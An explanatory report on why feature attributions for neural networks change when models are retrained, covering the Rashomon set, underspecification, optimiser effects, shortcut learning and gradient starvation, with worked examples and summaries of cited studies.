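# Overparameterisation and shortcut learning as sources of unstable explanations in neural networks

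## What it means for an explanation to be unstable

An explanation of a neural network's prediction is unstable if retraining the network on the same data, for the same task, changes which inputs the explanation ranks as important. *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation* (Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2023) describes a Bank of England experiment on credit-card default. The researchers trained many networks that differed in their random starting points and in settings such as size and learning rate, and compared those that classified more than 78% of test customers correctly. A customer's repayment status in the last month was the most important input in 34% of these networks and the least important in another 34%.

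Unstable explanations matter wherever somebody has to act on the reasons as well as on the prediction. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) trace part of the demand for explanations to law, including the notices that American lenders owe to applicants they turn down. Researchers disagree about what causes the instability. Some blame the number of adjustable values in a network, which may be more than the data can determine. Others point to shortcuts, decision rules that work on data like the training data and fail when conditions change. Instability may also come from input features that duplicate one another, or from noise in the explanation method.

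### Training, seeds and held-out data

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and puts the sum through a fixed curve. Weights make up most of the network's parameters. Training by gradient descent starts with random weights and adjusts them many thousands of times. Each time, it calculates how the error on the training examples would change if each weight moved slightly, then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error.

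Training involves several random choices, and a seed is a number that fixes them. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) used separate seeds for the starting weights, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. They could then vary one source of randomness while holding the other two fixed. Held-out data are examples that the developer keeps out of training to measure how well the model predicts new cases.

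Boosted trees are a common alternative to neural networks for tabular data. Gradient boosting adds small decision trees one at a time, in steps called boosting rounds, and fits each new tree to the errors left by the trees before it. Many versions grow each tree on a random sample of the rows, so the random seed affects these models too. Early stopping ends training when the error on held-out data stops falling, which for boosted trees sets the number of trees.

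### Feature attribution and SHAP

A feature attribution is a set of scores, one for each input feature, for how much that feature contributed to a model's prediction. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products. Chen and colleagues point out that using each product as its feature's score implicitly compares the feature with a value of zero. This score seems natural, but zero may be an absurd comparison for a feature such as an applicant's age.

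*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which compares a feature's value with what is typical. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Suppose Ann alone would earn a company a profit of 10, Ben alone 20, and the two together 50. Ann adds 10 if she arrives first and 30 if she arrives second, so her share is the average, 20. Ben's share is 30 by the same method. SHAP treats the features as the employees and the expected prediction, given the features known so far, as the profit. The scores add up to the difference between the model's prediction for the given case and its average prediction.

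For a linear model with independent features the calculation collapses to one line:

SHAP value of a feature = weight × (the feature's value − the feature's mean)

Take a model that scores default risk as 10 + 4 × (missed payments) − 0.2 × (age), in a population that averages one missed payment and 40 years of age. The average score is 6. A customer aged 50 with three missed payments scores 12. SHAP gives missed payments 4 × (3 − 1) = 8 and gives age −0.2 × (50 − 40) = −2, which together cover the distance from 6 to 12. (Lundberg and Lee's own statement of the linear case starts from the model's constant term, here 10. That adds up only if the features average zero; the average prediction is the right starting point in general.)

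Suppose a second training run produced −4 + 2 × (missed payments) + 0.2 × (age). The average score is still 6 and this customer still scores 12, but missed payments now gets +4 and age gets +2. Age lowered the customer's risk in the first model and raises it in the second. The two models agree on this customer by coincidence. They would agree on every customer only if age always equalled 35 plus five times the number of missed payments, so that one feature could replace the other. Statisticians call strong correlation between input features collinearity.

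Correlated features also split SHAP into two versions, which differ in how they replace the features treated as unknown. The marginal version draws replacement values from the data at large and ignores the known features; for linear models it gives the formula above. The conditional version draws values that are plausible given the known features. Chen and colleagues note that the conditional version can give credit to a feature the model never uses because that feature is correlated with one the model does use.

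Exact SHAP values take a lot of computation for most models. With 20 features, each value requires 524,288 subsets of the other features, so general-purpose software estimates the values from a random sample of subsets. Faster methods exist for particular kinds of model, such as linear models and trees.

There are many alternatives to SHAP. Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes as each input moves slightly from its current value. Occlusion methods blank out part of the input and record how much the output changes.

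### The Rashomon set

The idea that equally good models can rely on different variables is older than any of these methods. Breiman (2001) called it the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses describe the same crime very differently. His simplest example was linear regression. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and many of the resulting equations generally have a squared error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman set out three possible equations of this kind. Together they use fourteen different variables, only one of which appears in two equations.

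Breiman reported much the same for trees and neural networks. Removing a random 2–3% of the training data could give a quite different tree with almost the same test error. When he trained a small network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new random starting weights each time, he found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. He mentioned the network result only in passing, without naming the data set, and he calculated no attributions. Still, the network was small and had only three inputs, so the effect does not depend on modern scale. He used "instability" to mean that many different models have about the same error, so a slight change to the data or to how the model is built causes a jump from one to another.

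Apicella and colleagues credit the formal version, the Rashomon set, to Fisher and colleagues (2019). It contains every model in a chosen class whose error is within a small tolerance of the best:

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }

Here F is the class of models, L(f) is the error of model f on held-out data, L* is the lowest error of any model in F, and ε is the tolerance. If the best model is wrong on 20% of cases and ε is one percentage point, every model with an error of 21% or less belongs to the set.

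Nobody can list every model in this set for a neural network. Researchers train a pool of models and keep those that qualify, so they observe only the part of the set that their training procedure reaches. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) observe in *Rashomon in the Streets* that the definition also varies between studies. In their own experiment on predicting a vehicle's actions from traffic scenes, they kept every model that reached at least 95% of the best model's performance. All 100 of their boosted-tree models qualified, but only 32 of their 116 graph neural networks (networks that take objects and the relations between them as input) did. Apicella and colleagues used tighter tolerances, from 0.1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy.

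Membership means only that a model performs nearly as well as the best one, which may itself be poor. In the Bank of England's data, 77.88% of customers had good credit, so predicting good credit for everyone would nearly meet the 78% cut-off.

Two models with the same error rate can also make different predictions. On a yes-or-no task, two models that are each wrong on 10% of cases can disagree on as many as 20% of cases, and different explanations would be unsurprising there. Apicella and colleagues therefore compared attributions only where both models predicted the same class. They found that the size of the Rashomon set is a poor indicator of how much explanations agree. On their three tabular data sets, varying the starting weights mostly gave smaller sets than varying the data order or the dropout, yet it generally gave the lowest agreement between attributions. The differences were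 less pronounced on images.

### Measuring stability

Explanation stability is the extent to which attributions agree between models retrained for the same task. Researchers usually measure it in one of two ways. Spearman's rank correlation compares the complete rankings. For n features without ties, where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

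A value of 1 means identical rankings and −1 means exactly reversed ones. Top-k overlap is the number of features that appear in the top k of both rankings, divided by k.

Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) and top-k overlap can give very different impressions of how well two explanations agree. Suppose one network ranks eight features A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H and its retrained twin ranks them C, D, A, B, E, F, G, H. Four features have moved by two places each, so the sum of d² is 16 and ρ = 1 − 96/504, or about 0.81, which most readers would call good agreement. The top-2 overlap, however, is 0, because the first network's two leading features are A and B and the second's are C and D. At k = 4 the overlap is 1, because both networks have the same four features in their top four.

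Whether top-k overlap or rank correlation deserves more weight depends on how people use explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. Twenty-one of them described the set of top features as the most critical piece of information, and they typically looked at the top five to ten. This favours top-k overlap, at least where a person will read the explanation, because a high rank correlation can come from agreement about features that nobody looks at.

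Top-k overlap can be high by chance alone. Two random rankings of n features have an expected overlap of k/n. In one experiment, Krishna and colleagues used the top five of only seven features. Any two sets of five drawn from seven share at least three, so the overlap could not have fallen below 0.6. Spieker and colleagues corrected for this with Fleiss' kappa, which is zero when agreement is at chance level.

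Both measures can also miss a change of sign, since many studies rank features by the absolute size of their scores. The two credit models above put missed payments first and age second, so rank correlation and overlap would both show perfect agreement, even though age counts in the customer's favour in one model and against the customer in the other. Nineteen of the 25 data scientists said they would treat a difference like that as a disagreement.

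Attributions for a single prediction vary from one input to the next, so a fair test of retraining uses the same explained inputs for every model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that 37% of feature pairs had an unstable order when each seed had its own split into training and test data, compared with 23% when 50 models were trained on the same data and explained on one fixed test set. A new split also changes the training examples, so the explained inputs may not account for the whole difference, but a study that lets them vary will probably overstate the effect of the seed.

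### Four meanings of "instability"

The literature uses "instability", "fragility" and "multiplicity" loosely, and at least four different things go by these names.

In this report, an explanation is unstable if retraining the model with a different seed changes the attributions, even though the data, the explained inputs and the explanation method stay the same. Apicella and colleagues call the underlying phenomenon decision-basis multiplicity. They caution that low agreement between attributions is evidence that two models draw on different features, but does not prove that they work by different internal mechanisms.

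When an explanation changes because of a tiny change to the input, only one model is involved. Apicella and colleagues cite a definition by Ghorbani and colleagues (2019), who call an explanation fragile if someone can alter the input so that it looks the same to a person and gets the same prediction, but a substantially different explanation. A network's explanations could be fragile in this sense even if its attributions for the original input stayed much the same after every retraining.

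Explanations can also differ when the model and the input stay the same and only the explanation method changes. For example, SHAP and a gradient method can rank the features of one prediction differently. Krishna and colleagues applied six methods to a network trained on records of American criminal defendants, and for 10 of the 15 pairs of methods they found cases with a negative rank correlation. The methods disagree partly because they measure different quantities, so they could disagree even if every retraining produced an identical model.

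Finally, an explanation method that relies on random sampling can give different results when rerun on the same model and input. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows a loan refusal for which a second run of SHAP replaced all three top features. A study that retrains a network and reruns such a method each time measures both sources of variation together, so the variation from sampling is easy to mistake for an effect of retraining. Hwang and colleagues separate the two by using separate seeds for the model and the explainer and varying one at a time.

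## The view that too many parameters leave the solution undetermined

A system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations cannot have a single solution. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) compare training a neural network to solving such a system. The weights are the unknowns, and each training example places a condition on them. If there are more weights than conditions, many settings of the weights can fit the data equally well, and something other than the data, often the random seed, determines which one training reaches. On this view, explanations change after retraining because the new seed has produced a different model, and the new explanation may describe that model correctly.

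A model is overparameterised if it has enough adjustable numbers to fit its training data in many different ways. Such a model can be small by modern standards. One of the networks that Apicella and colleagues trained had 21 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and three outputs. It had about 72,000 adjustable numbers for 3,600 training examples, or about twenty per example.

Underspecification means that training data and held-out score do not determine which of several different solutions training reaches. Zuin and Veloso (2025), in *A 6 or a 9?*, attribute it largely to the number of parameters, but also cite Mei and Montanari for the rival position that it is common to every machine learning pipeline. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports that 87% of feature pairs had an unstable order in a neural network, against 37% in boosted trees. This gap seems to support the first position,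 but the paper offers two further reasons for it. The network needed an approximate version of SHAP, whereas trees allow an exact one, and the network may spread its use of the inputs across many hidden units.

### A model with two weights

A linear model with two inputs and one training case shows the mechanism. The model predicts w₁ × (input 1) + w₂ × (input 2). The training case has inputs (1, 1) and target 2, so any two weights that add up to 2 fit it exactly.

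The squared error is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)². Its slope is the same for both weights, 2(w₁ + w₂ − 2), so gradient descent moves them by the same amount. The difference between them therefore stays fixed while their sum moves to 2. If training starts at (0.6, −0.4), the sum has to rise by 1.8, so each weight gains 0.9 and training ends at (1.5, 0.5). If it starts at (−0.4, 0.6), it ends at (0.5, 1.5).

| Starting weights | Trained weights | Prediction for (1, 1) | Attributions for (1, 1) | Prediction for (1, 0) |
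|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, −0.4) | (1.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 1.5 |
| (−0.4, 0.6) | (0.5, 1.5) | 2 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 |

Each attribution here is a weight times a value. The first two models make the same prediction for the training case, but their explanations of it are reversed.

A second training case, with inputs (1, 0) and target 1, forces w₁ to equal 1, so w₂ must also equal 1 to fit the first case. Training now ends at (1, 1) from any starting weights, provided that it runs for long enough. A second case with inputs (2, 2) and target 4 would not have narrowed the solutions, because every pair of weights that fits the first case also fits that one. The number of examples therefore matters less than the number of independent conditions they impose.

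The last column of the table shows that the first two models disagree about the input (1, 0), so held-out data containing such cases could distinguish them. The models might still get the same score. If the correct weights are (1, 1), one model predicts 0.5 too much for (1, 0) and the other 0.5 too little, so their squared errors are identical. The two models make the same predictions only if the held-out data lacks cases that separate the inputs, as happens when one input duplicates the other. Having more weights than training examples does not by itself guarantee that such cases are absent.

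### What training leaves of the starting weights

The same thing happens in a linear model of any size. For a training example with inputs x and target y, the gradient of the squared error is 2x(w·x − y), which is a multiple of x. As *Direction Matters* (2020) explains, every step of gradient descent is therefore a combination of the training inputs, and no number of steps can move the weights in a direction perpendicular to all of them. If training continues until the model fits the data exactly, the result is

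trained weights = minimum-norm solution + the part of the starting weights perpendicular to the training inputs

The minimum-norm solution is the fitting solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. In the example it is (1, 1), with a sum of 2, compared with 2.5 for (1.5, 0.5). The starting point (0.6, −0.4) is the sum of 0.1 × (1, 1), which lies along the training inputs, and (0.5, −0.5), which is perpendicular to them. Training replaces the first part with (1, 1) and leaves the second unchanged. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) likewise explains that in linear regression the random start fixes one component of the solution, which gradient descent does not change.

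The perpendicular part explains how attributions can change while predictions stay the same. Its contributions to the prediction for any training case add up to zero, but the individual contributions need not be zero, so it can move credit between features without changing the training error. In the example, it adds 0.5 to one input's score and takes 0.5 from the other's.

The formula also holds for stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time, so the order of the examples does not affect which exact fit a linear model reaches. But in Apicella and colleagues' experiments on networks with hidden layers, the order of the data did affect the attributions, though on tabular data generally less than the starting weights did.

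Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that is positive, and zero otherwise. They supposed that the training data occupy only some of the directions available to them, as points on a flat sheet of paper occupy two of the three dimensions of a room. The first-layer weights keep their random starting values in the unused directions. The trained network remains sensitive to changes in those directions, and with high probability the gradient there has a length of at least

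√(kℓ / 2md)

where d is the number of inputs, ℓ the number of unused directions, m the number of hidden units and k the number of units active for the given input. If half the units are active and half the directions are unused, the bound is about 0.35.

Melamed and colleagues wanted to explain adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that flip the prediction, and they did not calculate attributions. But a gradient attribution consists of this same gradient, so part of it would be left over from the random initialisation. Real data only approximately satisfy their assumption. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, 153 directions account for 95% of the variance. In CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each, 216 directions do. The remaining directions carry the other 5%, which gives training a weak signal in them.

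### Redundant weights and different functions

Counting weights exaggerates how much freedom a model has, because different weights can compute the same function. Suppose a model with one input predicts a × b × (input), where a and b are adjustable weights. Trained on a single case with input 1 and target 2, it has two weights and one condition, like the earlier example. Infinitely many pairs fit, such as (1, 2) and (4, 0.5), but they all double the input, so they all give the same prediction and the same attribution for any input.

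Neural networks contain much of this redundancy. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the output. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 orderings that all compute the same function. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves the output unchanged. Attributions based on how the output responds to the inputs, such as exact SHAP values or gradients, are identical across these versions. Two retrained networks may therefore have completely different weights and still give the same explanations.

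Explanations differ when the functions differ. In the two-input model, the weights (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5) define different functions that agree wherever the two inputs are equal. The view that too many parameters leave the solution undetermined depends on this freedom to choose between different functions, and a surplus of weights does not prove that such freedom exists.

A solution can also be undetermined without surplus parameters. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a standard epidemic model with only two, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and early data determine only this rate, however many data points there are. A transmission rate of 0.4 a day with five infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does a transmission rate of 0.3 with ten infectious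 days. Yet the model predicts that about 15% of the population would be infected at the peak in the first case and 30% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data from different starting values, some of the predicted peaks were orders of magnitude apart.

### The experiments of D'Amour and colleagues

The modern argument about underspecification largely goes back to D'Amour and colleagues. Researchers already knew that a network could reach many solutions, but D'Amour and colleagues showed that these solutions behaved differently in ways that mattered, even in systems close to practical use. They retrained each model several times with small changes, such as a new seed, and checked that the held-out scores were nearly the same. They then ran "stress tests" on inputs that differed from the training data in specific ways. Large differences between the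 retrained models on a stress test meant that the training data had left the tested behaviour undetermined, whereas if all the models did worse, the fault might lie in the data.

In one case study, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones.

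Even on the ordinary images, two of these networks gave different labels 16% of the time. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions, they gave different labels about 51% of the time. The researchers repeated the tests with 30 copies of a larger network, all fine-tuned from one pretrained model. Their accuracy on ordinary images averaged 86.2%, again with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, but the standard deviation was 1.9 points on images with altered contrast.

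The second case study is more relevant to explanations, because it tested which information the models relied on. The models predicted acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from the health records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Doctors diagnose the condition from blood tests, but the timing of a test is also informative, because most patients have theirs in the morning, while those who need closer monitoring may have extra tests at other times. A model that relies on this timing could fail in a hospital with different routines.

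The researchers trained 15 recurrent networks, which process a patient's record step by step, using five random seeds for each of three network types. All 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure that combines how many true cases a model finds with how many of its alarms are correct. The researchers then shifted the time of day in the test records and, in a further experiment, also removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The scores fell and varied more between networks. Of two networks that differed only in their seed, one changed its risk predictions far more than the other. Both also changed some decisions about whether to raise an alarm, mostly for different patients or at different times.

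In a preliminary check, a model trained without the time stamps predicted equally well. So the networks did not need the time of day for the task, and how much they used it depended partly on the seed. This is good evidence that equally accurate networks can rely on different inputs. But D'Amour and colleagues did not calculate attributions. They also did not retrain the same networks with fewer parameters, so their case studies cannot show that the number of parameters was the cause.

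### What determines which solution training reaches

If several functions fit the data, other parts of the training procedure determine which one the model learns. In a linear model, the simplest way to remove chance from this choice is to start all the weights at zero. Gradient descent then always ends at the minimum-norm solution.

A network with hidden layers cannot start with all its weights at zero, because the slope for each layer's weights is then zero and training never begins. It can start close to zero, though. Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019), in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, studied networks with two layers and no nonlinear function between them. When training started near zero and took small steps, these networks learned solutions of gradually increasing rank, meaning that they began with the fewest independent combinations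 of the inputs and added more one by one.

Weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero during training, shrinks the leftover part of a random start. Melamed and colleagues showed that after T steps it has shrunk by the factor

(1 − ηλ)^T

where η is the step size and λ the strength of the penalty. Suppose η is 0.1 and λ is 0.01 in the two-weight example. The starting difference of 1 between the weights falls to 0.37 after 1,000 steps and to less than 0.01 after 5,000, which brings both starts close to (1, 1).

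In practice, weight decay is often much too weak to erase the effect of the seed. Apicella and colleagues used a step size of 0.001 and a weight decay penalty of 0.0001 on their tabular data. By the same formula, any part of the starting weights that the data did not affect would have shrunk by less than 2% over training, even allowing for momentum, a technique that made their steps effectively about ten times larger.

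Starting at zero or adding weight decay leads models to the same weights, but those weights can still be wrong. If the second case in the example had been (1, 0) with target 2 instead of 1, the correct weights would have been (2, 0). Training from zero on the first case alone would still have given (1, 1) every time, so the explanation would have been stable but incorrect.

The architecture can also narrow the choice of solutions. If the two-input model had to use one shared weight for both inputs, (1, 1) would be the only solution. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) argues that the kind of model largely determines the attributions. On one fixed split of the data, with all random variation in training removed, attributions from models of the same kind had a correlation of 1.000, except for neural networks. Attributions from neural networks had an average correlation of only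 0.552, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation of its account.

Finally, the solution depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. According to *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (2020), gradient descent finds the minimum-norm solution in overparameterised linear models, whereas methods from a broader family called mirror descent favour solutions that are small by other measures, depending on the method.

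A single training case with inputs (2, 1) and target 5 shows the difference. The gradient for the first weight is always twice the gradient for the second, so gradient descent from zero moves the first weight twice as far and ends at (2, 1), which gives attributions of 4 and 1. Adam, the most popular optimiser for neural networks, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. This cancels the factor of two, so both weights move equally and training ends at about (1.67, 1.67), which gives attributions of 3.33 and 1.67. Both models predict 5, and neither training run involved a random choice.

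### Optimisers and share prices

Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, tested how much the optimiser matters in real networks. The networks forecast the next day's volatility (how much a share price fluctuates) for S&P 500 companies from the previous 100 days' volatility. The researchers combined four architectures with three optimisers: plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), Adam, and Muon, a newer method that treats each layer's weights as a matrix. They trained each of the twelve combinations with 13 seeds and tested them on 564,795 held-out observations.

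The twelve combinations had very similar errors, between 0.575 and 0.591 on a scale where 1 means doing no better than always predicting the average. A simple linear model designed for volatility beat them all with 0.567. The researchers could not detect a difference in average error for 59 of the 66 possible pairs. This does not show that the errors are equal, but a separate test found them equal to within 0.005 for 31 pairs.

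Cortesi and colleagues then measured the typical distance between two models' predictions for the same observations. This distance depends only on what the models predict, so redundant weights cannot inflate it. To separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the starting weights, they trained new models from three sets of starting weights per architecture. From each set, they ran all three optimisers with the data in the same order. In eleven of twelve comparisons, switching the optimiser changed the predictions 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as switching the starting weights did under either optimiser. The exception was Adam against Muon in a transformer (the architecture behind most language models), where the two distances were about equal.

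Models trained with different optimisers made predictions that differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, although the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7% of it. In a recurrent network trained with Adam, SHAP assigned most of the importance to the most recent days, whereas with Muon it also assigned substantial importance to a band of days in the middle of the 100-day window. These profiles are medians over 13 seeds, so they are unlikely to be due to chance in a single run.

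The researchers used only three sets of starting weights per architecture, and they tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each optimiser. For the recurrent network, they chose a weight decay of 0.003 with Adam and 0.42 with Muon. Strictly speaking, the experiment therefore compares training recipes that differ in more than the optimiser.

The study also poses a problem for the simplest version of the view about parameters. Its simplest architecture had about 282,000 parameters and 2.29 million training observations, or about eight observations per parameter, and it did not come close to fitting the training data exactly. Yet models with nearly the same error still computed different functions, so having more parameters than examples isn't the only way for a solution to be undetermined. Noise is a likely reason, because when most of the variation in the target is unpredictable,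 many functions come about equally close to the best possible forecast. Apicella and colleagues cite Semenova and colleagues (2023), who found that noisier data tend to enlarge the Rashomon set.

### Whether implicit bias already settles the solution

Training has an implicit bias, meaning that it tends to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. The view has so far treated the choice between solutions as a matter of chance. If the bias always led to the same function, the extra weights would not make explanations unstable.

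Several theoretical results suggest that training favours particular solutions even when many fit the data. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (2021) shows that wide linear networks with one hidden layer tend towards the minimum-norm solution even from random starting weights. For deeper linear networks, *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) finds that suitable starting weights easily steer training to the same solution. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) shows that a wide network with a single input and one hidden layer of ReLU units connects the training points with the smooth curve that minimises a weighted measure of curvature.

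These results rule out the idea that training picks arbitrarily among the solutions that fit the data. However, most of them describe only the kind of solution that training reaches, and many solutions can be of that kind. In the linear case, gradient descent reaches the exact fit closest to the starting weights. *Direction Matters* points out that the name "minimum-norm bias" comes from the common practice of starting at zero. When the starting weights are random, the closest solution is random too. Both (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5) can be the closest, depending on the starting weights. In the ReLU result, the way the starting weights are drawn also affects which curve counts as smoothest.

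D'Amour and colleagues analysed a model in which the learned function depends on chance even though training always selects the minimum-norm solution. Its hidden layer has fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output weights. With more hidden units than training examples, many sets of output weights fit the training data exactly, and the set with the smallest norm depends on the random hidden weights. In the limit of very large models and data sets, with a fixed ratio of units to examples, two random draws of the hidden weights give the same held-out error but functions about as different as that error permits. The researchers could find a small shift in the inputs that roughly tripled one model's error and barely affected the other's.

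The experiments of Apicella and colleagues support the same conclusion for ordinary networks. All 100 models in each pool had the same architecture, optimiser, weight decay and training data, so they shared any implicit bias these create. Changing only the starting weights still changed the attributions. In the volatility study, repeated runs with one optimiser also gave measurably different predictions, although they generally differed less than runs with different optimisers.

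How much the outcome depends on chance varies with the scale of the starting weights, and perhaps with the width of the network. The result for wide linear networks suggests that adding units could make the outcome less random, the opposite of what one would expect if too many parameters left the solution undetermined. But under a standard random start, the bound that Melamed and colleagues proved for ReLU networks depends on the share of hidden units that are active, not on the total number of hidden units, so a wider network keeps just as much of the random start in its gradients.

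## The view that networks settle on shortcuts

A new seed can change an explanation only if it leads training to a different solution. When one solution is much easier to learn than the others, every run may reach it, and the explanations will then agree. Many researchers believe that neural networks often behave this way, and that the easiest solution is often a shortcut.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as rules that score well on standard tests but fail in harder conditions. If the cows in a set of training photographs nearly always stand on grass, a network can learn to detect the grass. It will do well on similar photographs but fail to recognise a cow on a beach. The paper's text example is BERT, a widely used language model, which seemed able to pick out the correct line of reasoning in written arguments. In the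 data set used to test this, looking for the word "not" was enough to beat chance, and BERT's performance fell to chance once researchers removed such cues.

Whether a rule is a shortcut depends on what people wanted the network to learn. Detecting grass is a shortcut if the network is meant to find cows, but it would be a sound method if the network were meant to find pastures.

### Shortcuts and underspecification

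Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit such data: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Accuracy on held-out pictures of the same kind cannot show which rule the network learned. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes.

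A shortcut is therefore one of the solutions that underspecified data do not rule out. Which of these solutions a network learns is largely a matter of chance on the view about parameters, but on the view about shortcuts it depends mostly on the features, the architecture and the training procedure. These stay the same when only the seed changes. Geirhos and colleagues note, for example, that a convolutional network could not have learned the location rule, because it applies the same detectors at every position in a picture.

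Networks trained with different random seeds can share a failure that is much larger than the differences between them. This happened when D'Amour and colleagues tested their image classifiers on pixelated images. Pixelation also removes detail that a sound rule would need, so shortcuts may not account for the whole fall in accuracy.

Most real shortcuts do not fit the training data perfectly. A few cows will be standing on beaches, so the data contain some evidence against using grass to identify cows. A good account of shortcuts must explain both why networks learn them first and why the exceptions often fail to correct them.

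### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple rules even when more complex ones would work as well or better. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by counting the cuts needed to separate the two classes with that feature alone. Their simplest feature needed one cut because its values were negative for one class and positive for the other. A more complex feature had five bands that alternated between the classes, so it needed four cuts.

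The researchers built a data set with one simple feature and 49 complex five-band features, each of which perfectly predicted the label alone. After training, they shuffled a feature's values among the test cases to break its link to the label, then measured performance again. The networks' accuracy fell to chance when the simple feature was shuffled, but their performance did not change when all 49 complex features were shuffled at once. When the researchers removed the simple feature, networks learned the complex ones and classified every case correctly, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the result.

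Shah and colleagues found the same with images that placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image classifiers used only the digit, even though one of them, GoogLeNet, could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

In a further test, the simple feature predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while each complex feature always did. The researchers tried 180 combinations of training settings for each of six network sizes. The best network of each size still relied on the simple feature alone and scored about 95%. In related tests on this kind of synthetic data, networks relied on the simple feature with each of three optimisers, and with starting weights whose scale varied by a factor of 100. In the volatility study by Cortesi and colleagues, however, changing the optimiser changed which days a network used. The difference suggests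 that the optimiser and the starting weights matter less when one feature is far easier to learn than the rest.

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, including overparameterised ones. After training, the weights on the simple feature are larger than those on the complex feature by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs. The weights on the complex feature hardly move from their random starting values.

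These leftover weights could mislead a study of explanation stability. Suppose two networks both depend on the same one of 50 features, and leftover random weights put the other 49 in unrelated orders. The top-1 overlap is 1. The expected sum of squared rank differences is 49 × (49² − 1) / 6 = 19,600, so

ρ = 1 − 6 × 19,600 / (50 × (50² − 1)) ≈ 0.06

Spearman's rank correlation would suggest that the explanations have almost nothing in common, even though the two networks use the same rule.

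All of this evidence comes from artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that no general, rigorous definition of a feature existed, so earlier studies relied on data sets whose features are easy to define. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their findings apply more widely. Nobody knows how many usable features ordinary photographs contain or how much those features differ in simplicity.

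### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias describes what networks learn. Gradient starvation is one proposed mechanism for it. It arises with cross-entropy, the usual error measure for classification, under which each training case pulls on the weights in proportion to the probability that the network still gives to the wrong answer. With two classes, that probability is

1 / (1 + eˢ)

where s is the network's score in favour of the right answer. At the start of training s is about 0 and the probability is 0.5. Suppose the network then learns a shortcut that raises s to 5 for every case that follows it. The probability falls to 0.0067, so these cases pull on the weights about 75 times less than before. Any other useful feature in the same cases loses the same pull, and the network may never learn it.

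*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates the effect with a network of 500 hidden units trained to separate two classes of points on a plane. In the original arrangement, no straight line could separate the classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, which opened a narrow straight gap between the classes, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a change of optimiser did not bring the curved boundary back, but a penalty on the size of the network's outputs did. This supports the proposed mechanism, in which large outputs weaken the pull.

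The paper also proves that when two features occur in the same cases, making the stronger one stronger reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof assumes a network so wide that it behaves almost as a linear function of its weights.

Gradient starvation can help when the dominant feature remains reliable after deployment, because it keeps the network from learning weaker features that would only lead it to overfit.

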